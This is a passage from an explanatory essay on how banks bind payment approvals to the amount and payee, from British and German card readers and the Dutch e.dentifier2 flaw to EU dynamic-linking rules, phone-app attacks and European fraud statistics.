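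They also ran a three-week experiment in which people installed apps on their own devices and saw warnings about the apps' permissions. People heeded the warnings much less by the end. The decline was slower for those who saw changing warnings, and they were still heeding them at a high rate at the end. According to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), an announcement from the researchers' university, the changes made people heed warnings "20 percent more of the time", which could mean a relative gain or 20 percentage points. The experiment was also much shorter than the years over which someone pays rent.

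If a trusted path's genuine prompt looks different each time, people have less reason to be suspicious of an imitation that looks unfamiliar. This is a small problem on a separate device where no other software can draw on the screen, and a larger one on a laptop.

Another approach is to make people deal with the important information before they can continue. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) compared dialogs that only highlighted this information with dialogs that temporarily blocked the risky option. In one of its three experiments, participants answered the same dialog repeatedly until a previously useless field contained something that mattered. People who had the blocking dialogs were two to three times as likely as the control group to make an informed decision. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, summarising the experiment, reported that only 14 per cent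 recognised the change at once, so even a threefold gain would leave many people missing it.

*Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) varied how often people saw a dialog before it changed. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, higher frequency cut the share who noticed the change at once to a third. In another online experiment, people who had got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a single security warning, and the effect depended on how similar the two looked. Customers may therefore pay less attention to a bank's payment confirmations if these look like the phone notifications they get from other companies.

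### Whether a false prompt still matters when the approval is bound

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded from the experiment with fake password windows that a trusted path is not enough by itself, because people who have a genuine prompt available will still answer fake ones, especially if legitimate programs keep asking for passwords in ordinary windows. They want operating systems to forbid programs from collecting login passwords outside the trusted path. By their reasoning, a trusted display does little to protect someone who will type the same password into a web page.

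One reply is that the problem lies in the password, which works for whoever has it. *SpoofKiller* (Jakobsson and Siadati, 2012) describes a login process meant to protect people even if a fraudster has tricked them, by having the browser or operating system respond differently to a login request. The same idea is stronger for approvals. If an approval is bound and involves no secret, faking it gives the attacker nothing to use, as with a fake UAC prompt that asks only for a click.

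Suppose a user wants to pay a landlord 250 euros, and the bank pays only when it receives a signature from a small separate device with its own screen and button. The device signs the amount, the payee and a unique order number, and the signing key never leaves the device. Malware on the user's laptop changes the order to 2,500 euros for a stranger, then displays a perfect copy of the approval window showing the original payment. The user clicks OK. The malware could have generated that click itself, and the bank still won't pay without the device's signature on the order for 2,500 euros.

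What the malware gains depends on what the false prompt asks for.

| What the user gives the false prompt | What the malware can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| A click on OK | Nothing |
| The bank password | Log in and prepare more orders, which still need the device's signature |
| The device's PIN | Nothing without the device, unless the PIN also works elsewhere |
| A code that is valid for any payment, if the bank accepts one | Approve the 2,500 euros |
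| A code computed from the rent order | Pay the landlord his 250 euros |

So the reply is right about the theft, as long as the bank accepts no weaker approval as a fallback. The order number also has to be unique, or the malware could reuse the approval and pay the landlord twice. "Nothing" is slightly too strong, because after the click the malware can display a false confirmation that the rent was paid, and the user may not find out until the landlord complains.

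To steal the money, the malware has to get the real device to sign the payment order, and the device will display 2,500 euros and a stranger's account number. The malware could use a false prompt to explain the genuine one, for example by saying that the bank is testing its systems and that the user should approve a sample payment shown on the device. The upgrade notice on the bank's website and the technical-problems message in the phone experiment were excuses of this kind, and many people accepted them.

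Those excuses explained a missing picture rather than a wrong amount of money, so their success rates don't transfer directly. I expect fewer people would accept 2,500 euros in place of 250. An altered account number is harder to notice, because few people know their landlord's by heart, and the user may have approved forty correct ones before it. With binding, the user no longer has to recognise a fake window, but still has to notice that a familiar prompt has changed, which only 14 per cent did immediately in the repeated-dialog experiment.

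## Bank card readers that show the transaction

Banks in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland have given customers small devices for approving payments, each with its own screen and buttons. Most look like a pocket calculator with a slot for a bank card. Millions of people have used one, and researchers have examined several models. The worst faults they found were that screens left out information about the transaction and that one Dutch reader relied on the connected computer to confirm the user's approval.

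### How a bank card signs a payment

The chip on a bank card holds a secret key that the bank also has. The card uses this key to compute a message authentication code, a number that depends on the key and the whole message. Nobody without the key can work out the right number for a different message. When a customer pays in a shop, the card computes such a code, which the card industry calls a cryptogram, over the details of the purchase. A reader for online banking makes the card do the same for an online payment.

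British banks used a Mastercard scheme called the Chip Authentication Program (CAP), whose specification was secret. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009), in *Optimised to Fail*, reconstructed it by recording the traffic between cards and readers and then building devices that imitated each. Real bank websites accepted the codes these devices produced. One CAP mode covers both the payee and the amount of a payment.

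1. The user puts the card in the reader, which has no connection to the computer, and types the PIN. The card checks it and locks after three wrong attempts.
2. The user types the payee's account number and the amount on the reader's keypad.
3. The card computes a cryptogram over these two numbers, a counter that rises with each use, and a flag showing that the PIN was right.
4. The reader shortens the cryptogram, which is too long to copy by hand. A filter stored on the card determines which bits to keep. On NatWest cards these were 20 bits of the cryptogram, 5 of the counter and 1 other. The reader shows the result as a number of up to eight digits.
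5. The user types that number into the bank's website. The bank has the same key, so it repeats the calculation for the order it received and compares the results.

Shortening a code makes it easier to guess. Someone who knew the rest of the code would have about a one in a million chance per try of guessing the 20 bits NatWest kept, and one in 131,000 for Barclays' 17. Either risk is acceptable if the bank blocks an account after a few wrong codes.

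To pay the landlord 250 euros, the user types the landlord's account number and the amount into the reader and copies the resulting code into the browser. If the malware attaches that code to its order for 2,500 euros, the bank calculates a different code and detects the change, even if the user has noticed nothing.

Some readers scan the payment details from the computer's screen so that the user doesn't have to type them. Malware on the computer can then give the reader its own order, such as 2,500 euros to a stranger's account, and the reader will display those details. The reader's code will be valid for that payment, so only the user can catch the theft, by noticing the wrong details on the display. Typing is therefore safer for people who don't read the display carefully, as long as they type the correct details.

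### Weaknesses in the British readers

CAP left each bank to decide which modes to use and what the numbers meant. NatWest and Barclays chose differently.

| Mode | What the user types after the PIN | Use in 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | Nothing | Barclays, for login |
| Respond | A number shown on the bank's website | NatWest, for payments |
| Sign | Account number and amount | Barclays, for payments |

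NatWest's number had eight digits. The first four were random, and the last four were the end of the payee's account number. The code did not cover the amount, so malware could change 250 to 2,500 without affecting the code. The money would still go to the landlord unless the thief had an account ending in the same four digits. A thief without one could display a number ending in his own account's last four digits and hope the user didn't know what those digits were for. Drimer and colleagues thought users probably wouldn't know, because the banks had not made the instructions clear.

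The Barclays reader asked for both the account number and the amount, but its prompt for the account number was just "REF:". The data that the reader sent to the card was also ambiguous. The same field held the website's number in respond mode and the account number in sign mode, so a signature on a payment of zero was also a valid response. A fraudster could ask a wary customer to sign a "test" payment of £0 and then use the code as a response. The risk was low at the time, because only the Barclays reader accepted zero and Barclays did not use respond mode.

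The Barclays codes also lacked freshness, meaning that the bank could not tell from a code when the card had produced it. A criminal could collect codes in advance through a tampered payment terminal in a shop. When the customer inserted the card and typed the PIN, the terminal would also secretly request a few banking codes from the card. Later someone would phone the customer, name the shop, report a suspicious transaction and ask for the online banking password. The codes would still work if the customer had not logged in since the purchase.

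NatWest's four random digits made this harder but didn't prevent it. If the terminal collected codes for 100 different random numbers, and the criminal then requested 100 payment screens from the bank, the chance of at least one match was about 63 per cent. The bank could have watched for jumps in the card's counter, but the counter rises whenever someone puts the card in a reader, so honest customers cause jumps too.

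The shop attack works because customers use the same card and PIN for shopping, cash withdrawals and online banking. This sharing also helps robbers. The reader shows whether a PIN is right, so a robber can check a victim's PIN on the spot, away from cash machines and their cameras. Drimer and colleagues cite two cases in which robbers had killed people over card PINs, and call the banks' failure to foresee the danger negligent. The Racal Watchword, an older device, gave a wrong code after a wrong PIN, with no sign of the error.

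A separate card used only for online banking would have stopped the shop attack. One of the researchers asked NatWest for one, but the bank refused. Barclays had raised its limit on online transfers from £1,000 to £10,000 after introducing the readers. Murdoch worked part-time for Cronto, whose rival system the paper describes favourably. However, the weaknesses follow from the protocol, and anyone with a card and a reader could check them.

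#### What a code proves to the bank

A correct code shows the bank that someone used the right card and PIN, but not that the person read anything on a trusted display. CAP readers contain no secret of their own, so a program on a computer with an ordinary card slot can generate the same codes. At least one such program existed by 2009. If customers used one for convenience, malware on the same computer could read the PIN and request codes at will.

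Drimer and colleagues proposed putting a key in every reader, which would amount to a simple form of attestation but would stop customers from borrowing each other's readers. The banks don't seem to have taken up the idea. In January 2025 Barclays still told customers, in *PINsentry card readers for Online Banking*, that they could use another bank's reader.

The code is also weaker evidence in a dispute than a digital signature would be. The bank holds the same key as the card, so an outsider can't tell which of them computed the code. According to Drimer and colleagues, a bank before the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British banks, only had to claim that a chip was read and a PIN was used.

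### German chipTAN and the batch transfer

Before German banks adopted card readers, customers approved each payment with a transaction number (TAN) from a printed list. Criminals could steal these numbers with a fake website, so the banks numbered the entries and asked for a particular one each time, so that a stolen TAN would be useless for another payment. In 2005, RedTeam, a group of security researchers in Aachen, showed that malware could replace the payment order before the bank asked for the TAN. Criminals were doing this to real customers by 2008.

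With chipTAN comfort, which the German savings banks were introducing in 2009, the customer enters the payment on the computer. The bank's page then shows five bars that flicker between black and white, and the customer holds the reader against the screen, where five light sensors pick up the data. The reader shows the account number and the amount, the customer confirms each, and the card produces a TAN for that payment only. The light carries data only from the screen to the reader, so the computer can't send the reader commands and read back its answers.

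The German specification had already dealt with several of the British faults. It let the bank choose precise prompts such as "account number", included the transaction type in the calculation, and allowed a random number of up to seven digits for freshness.

*Man-in-the-Middle-Angriffe auf das chipTAN comfort-Verfahren im Online-Banking* (2009), by RedTeam Pentesting, the company that grew out of the Aachen group, reports three attacks that malware on the customer's computer can carry out without tampering with the reader or breaking the cryptography.

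The simplest attack targets batch transfers, in which a customer approves several payments with one TAN. The reader showed only the total and the number of payments, so malware could replace every account number with the thief's without changing either figure. A firm paying forty salaries would confirm the correct total for forty payments and send all the money to one person, with no way to detect the change.

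Single payments were open to a disguised version of the same attack. When the user orders the 250 euro payment to the landlord, the malware creates a batch containing one payment of 250 euros to the thief. The reader shows 250 euros and the number 1. The malware also changes the bank's instructions on the web page to tell the user to check the amount and the number of payments. A user who remembers that the reader normally shows an account number might become suspicious, but the web page matches the reader's display.

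The third attack exploited the length of international account numbers (IBANs), which can have up to 34 characters. The reader showed six characters of the thief's IBAN: the third, the fourth and the last four. The malware changed the positions given on the page to places where the same characters occurred in the landlord's IBAN.

According to RedTeam Pentesting's press release *Online-Banking* (2009), the company took a few days to write a program that automated one of the attacks, and it diverted a transfer in a demonstration. RedTeam still preferred chipTAN to numbered lists, because none of the attacks could change the amount unnoticed. It advised banks to teach customers what the reader should show for each kind of order and, in the longer run, to show all the payment details.

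Criminals found a way around the reader that didn't depend on a gap in what it displayed. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2012), in *Man-in-the-Middle Bank Fraud Attack*, quotes a description of malware called Tatanga, which chose the victim's most lucrative account and started a transfer. It then displayed a message saying that the bank was testing chipTAN and asking the customer to generate a TAN for the test. Similar excuses led people to log in without their security picture in the laboratory, but here the excuse disguised a real payment. The description doesn't include a success rate.

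Later readers used a camera instead of reading flickering bars. Cronto's system put a special barcode on the web page, and a phone or dedicated reader photographed it and decoded the full payment details. Some German banks offer similar readers under the name photoTAN. *On App-based Matrix Code Authentication in Online Banking*, a paper from the University of Erlangen, judges the dedicated photoTAN reader about as safe as chipTAN for customers who check the display carefully.

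### The Dutch reader and its OK button

A USB cable can carry a whole payment order to the card reader and the response back to the computer, so the user needn't copy anything. ABN AMRO, one of the three largest Dutch banks, gave its customers the e.dentifier2, a reader that worked with or without a cable. Its maker, the Swedish company Todos, later became part of the card manufacturer Gemalto, which marketed the design as "Sign What You See". Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues recorded and altered the USB traffic to find out how the connected mode worked (*Designed to Fail*, 2012).

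1. The computer tells the reader to ask for the PIN. The user types it on the reader, and the card checks it.
2. The computer sends the reader a text to display and a number that it does not display.
3. The reader shows the text, and the user presses OK.
4. The reader reports to the computer that the user pressed OK.
5. The computer tells the reader to have the card compute the cryptogram.
6. The card computes it over a value derived from the text and the number, and the reader sends the result back to the computer.

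The fault is in the fourth and fifth steps. The reader carried out the command to sign without checking that anyone had pressed OK. Malware could send the text and immediately follow it with the command, and the card would sign. The command also cleared the screen, so the user saw the text for less than a second. Blom and colleagues carried out the attack in a real online banking session. The user still had to type the PIN, but did so before the payment appeared.

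Blom and colleagues suspect that the fault grew out of a useful feature. The screen held 68 characters, so the reader showed longer messages in parts, and pressing OK brought up the next part. OK could therefore mean either "show me more" or "sign". The reader could not distinguish the two, so the designers left that to the computer. Blom and colleagues argue that ordinary testing would have exposed the problem, since the reader had so few commands and internal states that a tester could try every command in every state.

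The manufacturer had called the product "the most secure sign-what-you-see end-user device ever seen". ABN AMRO responded quickly when the researchers sent it a video of the attack. The bank confirmed from its own logs that the attack was real and contacted the supplier, which developed a corrected reader for release during 2012. The supplier said no other customer used the system with this weakness.

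Correcting the OK button would not have exposed a changed recipient. For a bank transfer, the reader showed only the number of payments and the total, even when there was a single payment. If malware redirected a 250-euro payment to the attacker's account, the screen would still show one transaction of 250 euros. RedTeam had found the same omission in German batch transfers three years earlier, but here it affected every payment.

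The Swedish bank Handelsbanken had a connected reader that displayed only a progress bar while the customer typed the PIN, and SEB, also Swedish, left its reader's display unused. Customers had to rely on the web page for the payment details, so the reader protected their PIN but not their payments.

### An encrypted connection that ends in the device

Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Zurich moved the user's end of the encrypted connection to the bank from the computer to a separate device, the Zone Trusted Information Channel (ZTIC). It is the size of a memory stick and has a small screen and buttons for OK and Cancel. The computer's browser connects to the bank through the ZTIC, which encrypts and decrypts the traffic using keys that never leave the device. The computer only passes the encrypted data on to the internet.

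When the user sends the rent order, malware in the browser can still change it to a payment of 2,500 euros to a stranger. The altered order has to pass through the ZTIC, which recognises it as a payment, holds it back and shows the details. The order goes to the bank only after the user presses OK. Malware can't change it after it leaves the ZTIC, because the connection to the bank is encrypted.

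IBM's device applies the user's decision directly to the order it is holding, so there is no signing command that the computer could send early. Its display is also harder to misuse. IBM's engineers describe the device as a window to the server, whereas the Dutch reader showed any text that a program on the computer sent it. Such text would not help an attacker get a different order approved, but it could support a phone scam or a fake test.

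The ZTIC requires more trusted code than a card reader does, because it contains a complete encryption library and a program that picks out sensitive operations from web traffic. Everything else passes without a prompt, so if the program failed to recognise a payment, perhaps after the bank redesigned its site, the payment could go through without the user seeing it.

UBS was the first bank to offer IBM's ZTIC, according to Finextra's *UBS rolls out IBM ZTIC security hardware to online customers*. Swiss companies got it free and private customers paid 65 francs. British banks gave customers their card readers for free, though Drimer and colleagues put the cost of a full signature device with a trustworthy display at 100 dollars or more.

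### What the screen leaves out

A user approves only what the screen shows. Whoever controls the computer can choose the rest, even if the code or signature covers it.

| Reader | What the user could check | What malware could still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NatWest, 2009 | Last four digits of the payee's account | The amount |
| Barclays, 2009 | Account number and amount | Neither, if the user had the right account number |
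| chipTAN, single payment, 2009 | Account number and amount | The payee, by disguising the payment as a batch |
| chipTAN, batch, 2009 | Total and number of payments | Every payee |
| ABN AMRO, connected, 2012 | Total and number of payments | Every payee |

Omitting the payee's account number is more serious than omitting the amount, because a thief who can change only the payee gets the 250 euros, while one who can change only the amount sends the landlord 2,500 euros and gains nothing. A screen with room for one detail should therefore show the account number, but the batch screens showed the amount. UBS seems to have understood this, since Finextra reports that the bank's device displayed the payee's account number for confirmation.

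People can compare a name more easily than an account number, but Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled in March 2026 that the reader need not show the payee's name to meet the legal standard for strong authentication (*Anforderungen an eine starke Kundenauthentifizierung im manuellen chipTAN-Verfahren*, 2026). The ruling concerned manual chipTAN, in which customers type the details into the reader themselves.

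Showing everything also has drawbacks. Paying forty salaries would put forty account numbers on a tiny screen, and few people would read the thirtieth as carefully as the first. The Dutch fault probably came from an attempt to show longer messages. Weigold and Hiltgen (2011), in *Secure confirmation of sensitive transaction data in modern Internet banking services*, propose asking customers for confirmation less often. The customer confirms a payee on the trusted device, and lists of approved payees determine which later payments need confirmation. A salary run to forty known employees would then need little checking, and a new account number among them would stand out.

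Exempting small payments from confirmation lets malware take a limited sum without any prompt. As of August 2026, UBS lets customers set their own limit for payments to new recipients without extra confirmation, up to a total of 1,500 francs a month. For a customer with the highest limit, the altered rent payment of 2,500 euros would trigger a confirmation, but 250 euros diverted to the thief would not.

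In *The Radboud Reader*, Poll and De Ruiter (2013), two members of the Dutch team, describe a later design for a simple device that displays only text the smart card has authenticated. Malware could then not write on the screen, but the bank would still have to decide what to put there.

### Readers in 2025 and 2026

Banks still issue card readers, though several now steer customers towards phone apps. In April 2026, Nationwide's *Online banking with a card reader* said that the British building society sends a reader to everyone who registers for online banking and asks for it when they pay someone new. In January, Birmingham Live's *Nationwide customers can take selfies to verify ID instead of card reader* (2026) had reported that customers could take a selfie instead. A selfie shows who is paying but does not, on its own, confirm the payee or the amount, as the reader was meant to do.

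Barclays also still supports its readers. The banking commentator Chris Skinner (2025) complained in December that he had locked himself out by choosing the card reader login when he wanted the phone login.

German savings banks offer both chipTAN card readers and the pushTAN app for authorising payments. In May 2026, one near Munich listed both methods in Sparkasse's *Instructions and help*. In June, another savings bank, BLSK, was urging customers to give up their readers for the app in *Change from chipTAN to pushTAN*. As of December 2025, the consumer advice centre Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg rated the security of chipTAN with a reader "very high".

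UBS no longer accepts the Zurich device for login. It has replaced the device with a phone app and tells customers how to dispose of it. The older card and reader remain available, and as of July 2026 UBS still required them, or a card with its own display, for some security steps such as reactivating the app.

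## European payment law and the move of confirmations onto one phone

Since September 2019, banks in the European Union have had to tie the approval of an online payment to its amount and payee. EU payment law calls this dynamic linking. The better card readers already did this, but the law requires it for every method of approval, including an app on the phone that the customer uses for banking. Using one phone for both banking and approval removed the separate screen and buttons that had made card readers hard to attack.

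### What the law requires of an approval

The second Payment Services Directive, which the EU adopted in 2015, requires banks to use strong customer authentication. The customer must give at least two independent proofs from different categories, which are something they know, such as a PIN, something they have, such as a phone or card, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Article 97(1) applies this rule when a customer logs in to an account online, starts an electronic payment or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. For remote payments, Article 97(2) also requires the authentication to "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee".

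The second rule covers only payments. A customer who logs in or registers a new phone has to give two proofs, but the directive does not require the resulting code to be specific to that action. Criminals exploit such approvals. The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, a summary of the European Payments Council's latest survey of threats, includes digital-wallet provisioning fraud, in which a thief adds the victim's card to a wallet on the thief's own phone. The victim may have to confirm this step, and the thief's phone can then approve payments itself.

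The European Commission set out the details of dynamic linking in Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which supplements the directive. The table shows how Article 5, in the chapter on *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, applies to the rent payment of 250 euros that malware changes into a payment of 2,500 euros to a stranger.

| Requirement in Article 5 | What it means for the rent |
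| --- | --- |
| The payer is made aware of the amount and the payee | The approval screen has to show the order the bank received, 2,500 euros to the stranger |
| The code is specific to that amount and payee | A code for 250 euros to the landlord cannot approve anything else |
| The code the bank accepts matches what the payer agreed to | The bank has to check the code against the order it is about to carry out |
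| Any change to the amount or payee makes the code invalid | If malware alters the order after the approval, the bank has to refuse it |
| The amount, the payee and the information on the screen stay confidential and unaltered throughout | Malware must not be able to make the approval screen show 250 euros |

The code protects the user completely if the malware acts only after the approval. But malware in a browser normally acts before the order reaches the bank, so the code is valid for the thief's order. As with the card readers that scan payment details from the computer, only a user who reads the approval screen can then stop the payment.

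The last row of the table comes closest to requiring a trusted display. It requires a result but lets the bank choose how to achieve it. Article 5 does not mention a separate device, a reserved part of the screen or a physical button. It also doesn't specify how the screen should identify the payee, so the Bundesgerichtshof could accept a card reader that doesn't show the payee's name.

The recitals to the regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), also allow several kinds of proof, including one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods, so as not to favour one technology. A bank can therefore accept either a code that it could have computed itself, as with the British card readers, or a signature that only the customer's device could have made. The bank does not need attestation of the device either.

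#### Batches and changing amounts

When a customer approves several payments together, Article 5 requires the code to be specific to the total and the payees. This goes further than the German readers did in 2009, when their screens showed only the total and the number of payments. If a firm approves forty salaries and malware then replaces the account numbers, the bank has to reject the code.

The batch rule does less against the attack that RedTeam demonstrated, in which malware replaced the account numbers before the reader computed the code. A code specific to forty wrong payees would meet the rule, and only a person reading the payees could catch the fraud. The rule covers the code but not how a small screen should show forty payees. The general duty to make the payer aware of the payee still applies, but a bank could argue about what that duty requires for a long list.

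Shops complain, by contrast, that the binding is too tight. If an item is out of stock, an online grocery order can change after the customer has approved it. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, objects that customers then have to authenticate a second time, and has proposed an alternative that tolerates some change in the amount. This would reduce security less than it may seem to, because the approval could still be tied to the payee, which is what a thief needs to change. The regulation already covers payments whose final amount is unknown by having the customer approve a maximum.

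#### Payments without an approval

Banks may skip strong authentication for some payments, including small ones, repeat payments and payments to recipients on a list the customer has approved. They may also skip it for remote payments of up to 500 euros that they assess as low risk based on their own analysis. The bank is then liable if the payment was unauthorised.

If the landlord is on the user's list of trusted payees, the real rent can go out without a prompt, while an altered order to pay a stranger would normally trigger one, so a thief would do better to get onto the list. Adding a payee requires strong authentication, but a customer who approves a thief by mistake may see no prompt for later payments to that payee. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and its central bank (ECB), found a higher fraud rate for credit transfers to listed payees than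 for credit transfers generally, though both rates were only a few thousandths of one per cent.

### One phone for both proofs

Strong authentication needs two independent proofs, so that a thief who gets one doesn't automatically get the other. A bank card and a memorised PIN easily meet this requirement. Independence is harder to ensure when one phone holds the signing key and also receives the PIN or reads the fingerprint, because malware that controls the phone may reach both proofs.

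Article 9 of the delegated regulation requires a bank to ensure that the breach of one proof does not compromise the reliability of the other. If either proof or the code passes through a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank must also take measures against the risk that the device is compromised. These must include separate secure execution environments, mechanisms to ensure that nobody has altered the software or the device, and mechanisms to limit the consequences if someone has.

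Article 9 refers to "secure execution environments" created through the software installed on the device. The phrase does not refer specifically to the trusted execution environment built into many phone processors, which runs isolated from the main operating system. A bank can plausibly argue that the ordinary separation between apps is enough, since Android and iOS both stop one app from reading another's data. But the operating system enforces that separation, so malware that takes over the operating system can remove it. The trusted computing base for the approval would then include all of the phone's system software.

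Article 9 allows the user to enter and approve the rent payment on the same phone. If malware on that phone falsifies both screens, the bank has failed to meet Article 5's requirement to keep the displayed information unaltered. It may still have complied with Article 9, which requires measures to reduce the risk but not that they always succeed.

### From two devices to one app

Channel separation means keeping the channel that starts a payment apart from the one that confirms it. It was originally a side effect of the equipment, because customers banked on a computer and got their codes from a card reader, a hardware token or a text message. The bank could assume that a criminal who controlled the computer did not also control the other device.

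*FIDO2 With Two Displays* (2022) proposes a way to approve web transactions that aims to keep them safe as long as at least one of the user's two devices is free of malware, a property it calls one-out-of-two security. In the prototype, the user works in a browser on one device and sees the transaction in an app on a separate phone.

The separation disappeared gradually. In summer 2014, many of the eleven British banks surveyed in *They brought in the horrible key ring thing!* (2015) still gave customers hardware tokens, and only Barclays, HSBC and First Direct offered a phone app for authentication. German banks introduced apps that received or computed transaction numbers. The two channels stayed separate if customers banked on a computer, but not if they installed the app on the same phone as their banking app.

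When the banking app and the code app are on the same phone, the user enters a rent payment in the first, then checks the details and approves it in the second. This resembles using a card reader, but both apps' displays now depend on the same operating system. Some banks have since combined the two into a single app where the user both enters and approves the payment. Malware that can alter this app can falsify both steps, and the user has no second app in which to check the details.

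Tagada (2026), a payments vendor, describes approval inside the bank's own app as the most common method for consumers. The app shows the payee and the amount, the customer uses a fingerprint or PIN, and the app signs the details with a key in protected hardware on the phone. The hardware prevents malware from copying the key to another machine, but a compromised app can still show one order and get a signature on another, because the hardware can't check what is on the screen. Some Android phones have let trusted code draw the prompt, but dynamic linking does not require banks to use this feature.

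### Attacks on app-based codes

In 2015, Vincent Haupert and Tilo Müller of the University of Erlangen demonstrated an attack on the pushTAN app of the German savings banks, on a phone that also had the savings banks' banking app. They assumed that malware had gained root access, the highest level of control over Android, for example through an unpatched flaw.

1. The user enters 250 euros for the landlord in the banking app.
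2. The malware changes the order to 2,500 euros for the thief before it leaves the phone.
3. The bank sends the details of the order it received to the code app, along with a code that is valid only for that order.
4. The malware changes the code app's display back to 250 euros and the landlord.
5. The user compares the two apps, finds that they agree and approves.

The bank has a code specific to the order's amount and payee, so the dynamic linking passes its server's check. The fourth step would have failed on a separate card reader.

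Haupert and Müller later attacked photoTAN apps in the same way, in the paper on matrix codes that judged the dedicated photoTAN reader about as safe as chipTAN. PhotoTAN normally uses the camera to read a barcode from another screen. When a customer banks on the phone itself, there is no other screen to scan, so the banking app passes the order directly to the code app. This removes the second device, which scanning had required almost by accident.

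#### Apps that defend themselves

Banks responded by hardening their apps. A hardened app checks for signs that someone has gained root access, attached a tool for inspecting running programs or modified the app itself, and shuts down if it finds any. This is one way to provide the mechanisms against altered software that Article 9 requires.

Haupert, Müller and three colleagues examined the method in *Honey, I Shrunk Your App Security* (2018), surveying the commercial products for Android and studying a leading one, Promon Shield, in detail. About a hundred companies then used it in apps with more than 100 million users. The researchers found that they could defeat it either by removing the protection from the app's file, which produced a working copy without it, or by switching the protection off while the app was running, without changing the file.

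For either attack, a criminal has to get the altered copy installed in place of the real app, or already have enough control of the phone to interfere with a running one. The app's checks then run on a system that the malware controls, so the malware can feed them false answers. A supplier can make this laborious and change the checks with each release, but many banks buy the same product, so one successful method may work against many apps.

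In a short 2019 paper, *How to Attack PSD2 Internet Banking*, Haupert and Stephan Gabert examined attacks on banks that follow the directive's new rules.

### How much the attacks matter in practice

The savings banks replied to the 2015 demonstration that it had used an outdated version of the pushTAN app and that customers with the current version were safe. Haupert then defeated the newer version as well, and presented the result that December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. A better argument for the banks was that the attack required malware with deep control of the phone, written for a particular bank's apps and updated as they changed.

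The fraud figures give that argument some support. Banks separately report payments in which a fraudster modified a customer's order, as in the altered rent payment. According to the EBA and ECB, these made up only about 1 to 2 per cent of the value of credit transfer fraud in each half-year from 2022 to 2024. In 2024 that would be between 25 and 50 million euros across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

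This figure may be too low. When malware falsifies both screens, the bank holds a valid approval from the customer's own phone, so it may classify the case as something else or not accept it as fraud. The figure also doesn't show why such fraud is rare. Dynamic linking may have made it difficult, phones may be harder to infect than the Windows PCs of 2009, or criminals may have found easier methods. The European Payments Council still lists mobile malware among current techniques. Such malware doesn't always need root access. An Android app can read other apps' screens and press their buttons if the victim is persuaded to grant it the permissions meant for accessibility tools.

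In a statement accompanying the fraud report, the EBA (2025) said that strong authentication remained effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed for, especially with cards. Card payments within the European Economic Area had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. For credit transfers, however, authenticated payments had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones. The EBA and ECB attribute this to banks skipping authentication mainly for payments that are of little use to thieves, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. That explanation is reasonable, but it means neither comparison isolates the effect of authentication.

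### Payments that customers were tricked into approving

Dynamic linking cannot help when the user is deceived about the reason for a payment. For example, a caller claiming to be from the bank might tell the user that criminals are emptying the account and that the money must go to a "safe" one. The user enters 2,500 euros and the account number the caller dictates. The app shows both correctly, and the user approves them. A hardware device with a perfect trusted display would show the same details.

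Manipulation of the payer is now the main form of credit transfer fraud in Europe. According to the EBA and ECB, it made up 74 per cent of such fraud by value in 2024, up from 65 per cent in 2023, and 71 per cent by number of payments, up from 55. Credit transfer fraud came to 2.5 billion euros out of 4.2 billion for all types of payment, so transfers made by manipulated payers account for about 44 per cent of all the payment fraud in the report. With cards, by contrast, the fraudster issued the order in over 90 per cent of fraud by value.

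Manipulation also explains the recent growth. Credit transfer fraud rose by 24 per cent, or nearly 500 million euros, in 2024. On the rounded figures, fraud by manipulation grew by slightly more than that amount, while all other credit transfer fraud fell slightly. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), citing the Central Bank of Cyprus, reports that total payment fraud in the euro area reached 1.9 billion euros in the second half of 2025, 8 per cent more than a year earlier, and that credit transfer fraud rose by about 15 per cent.

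Customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, compared with 38 per cent for card fraud. Banks generally have to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but a victim who was tricked into approving a payment appears to have authorised it. The EBA and ECB note that legal thinking has changed, and that an authenticated payment can no longer automatically count as an authorised one. A signature made through a trusted path can therefore show what the user approved and, on a good device, that the screen was genuine, but it can't show that the user understood what the payment was for.

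Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of whether the payee's name matches the account number. If a thief has changed the account number in a landlord's e-mail, a user who enters the landlord's name with that number should get a warning. Even an accurate trusted display would not reveal this fraud. A fraudulent caller can still tell the victim to expect the warning and ignore it, and malware on the phone could hide the warning unless the bank sends it to a screen the malware can't reach.

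### What the Payment Services Regulation would change

The EU is replacing the directive with a Payment Services Regulation, alongside a third Payment Services Directive. The regulation was not yet law in late November 2026. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the Commission proposed the package in June 2023, and the Parliament and the Council of the EU reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The Council adopted its formal position at the end of October 2026, and the Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two. The full Parliament was provisionally due to vote on 14 December 2026 and could amend or reject the text only with an absolute majority of its members.

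Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main fraud rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Until then, the 2015 directive and the delegated regulation, including its Articles 5 and 9, remain in force.

The largest change is that a bank will have to refund the full amount when a fraudster impersonates it, provided that the customer promptly reports the fraud to the bank and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that customers lose this right if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which the bank has to prove. The rule covers the caller with the "safe" account but not investment scams, romance scams or callers posing as police officers, although the approval looks the same to the bank in each case.

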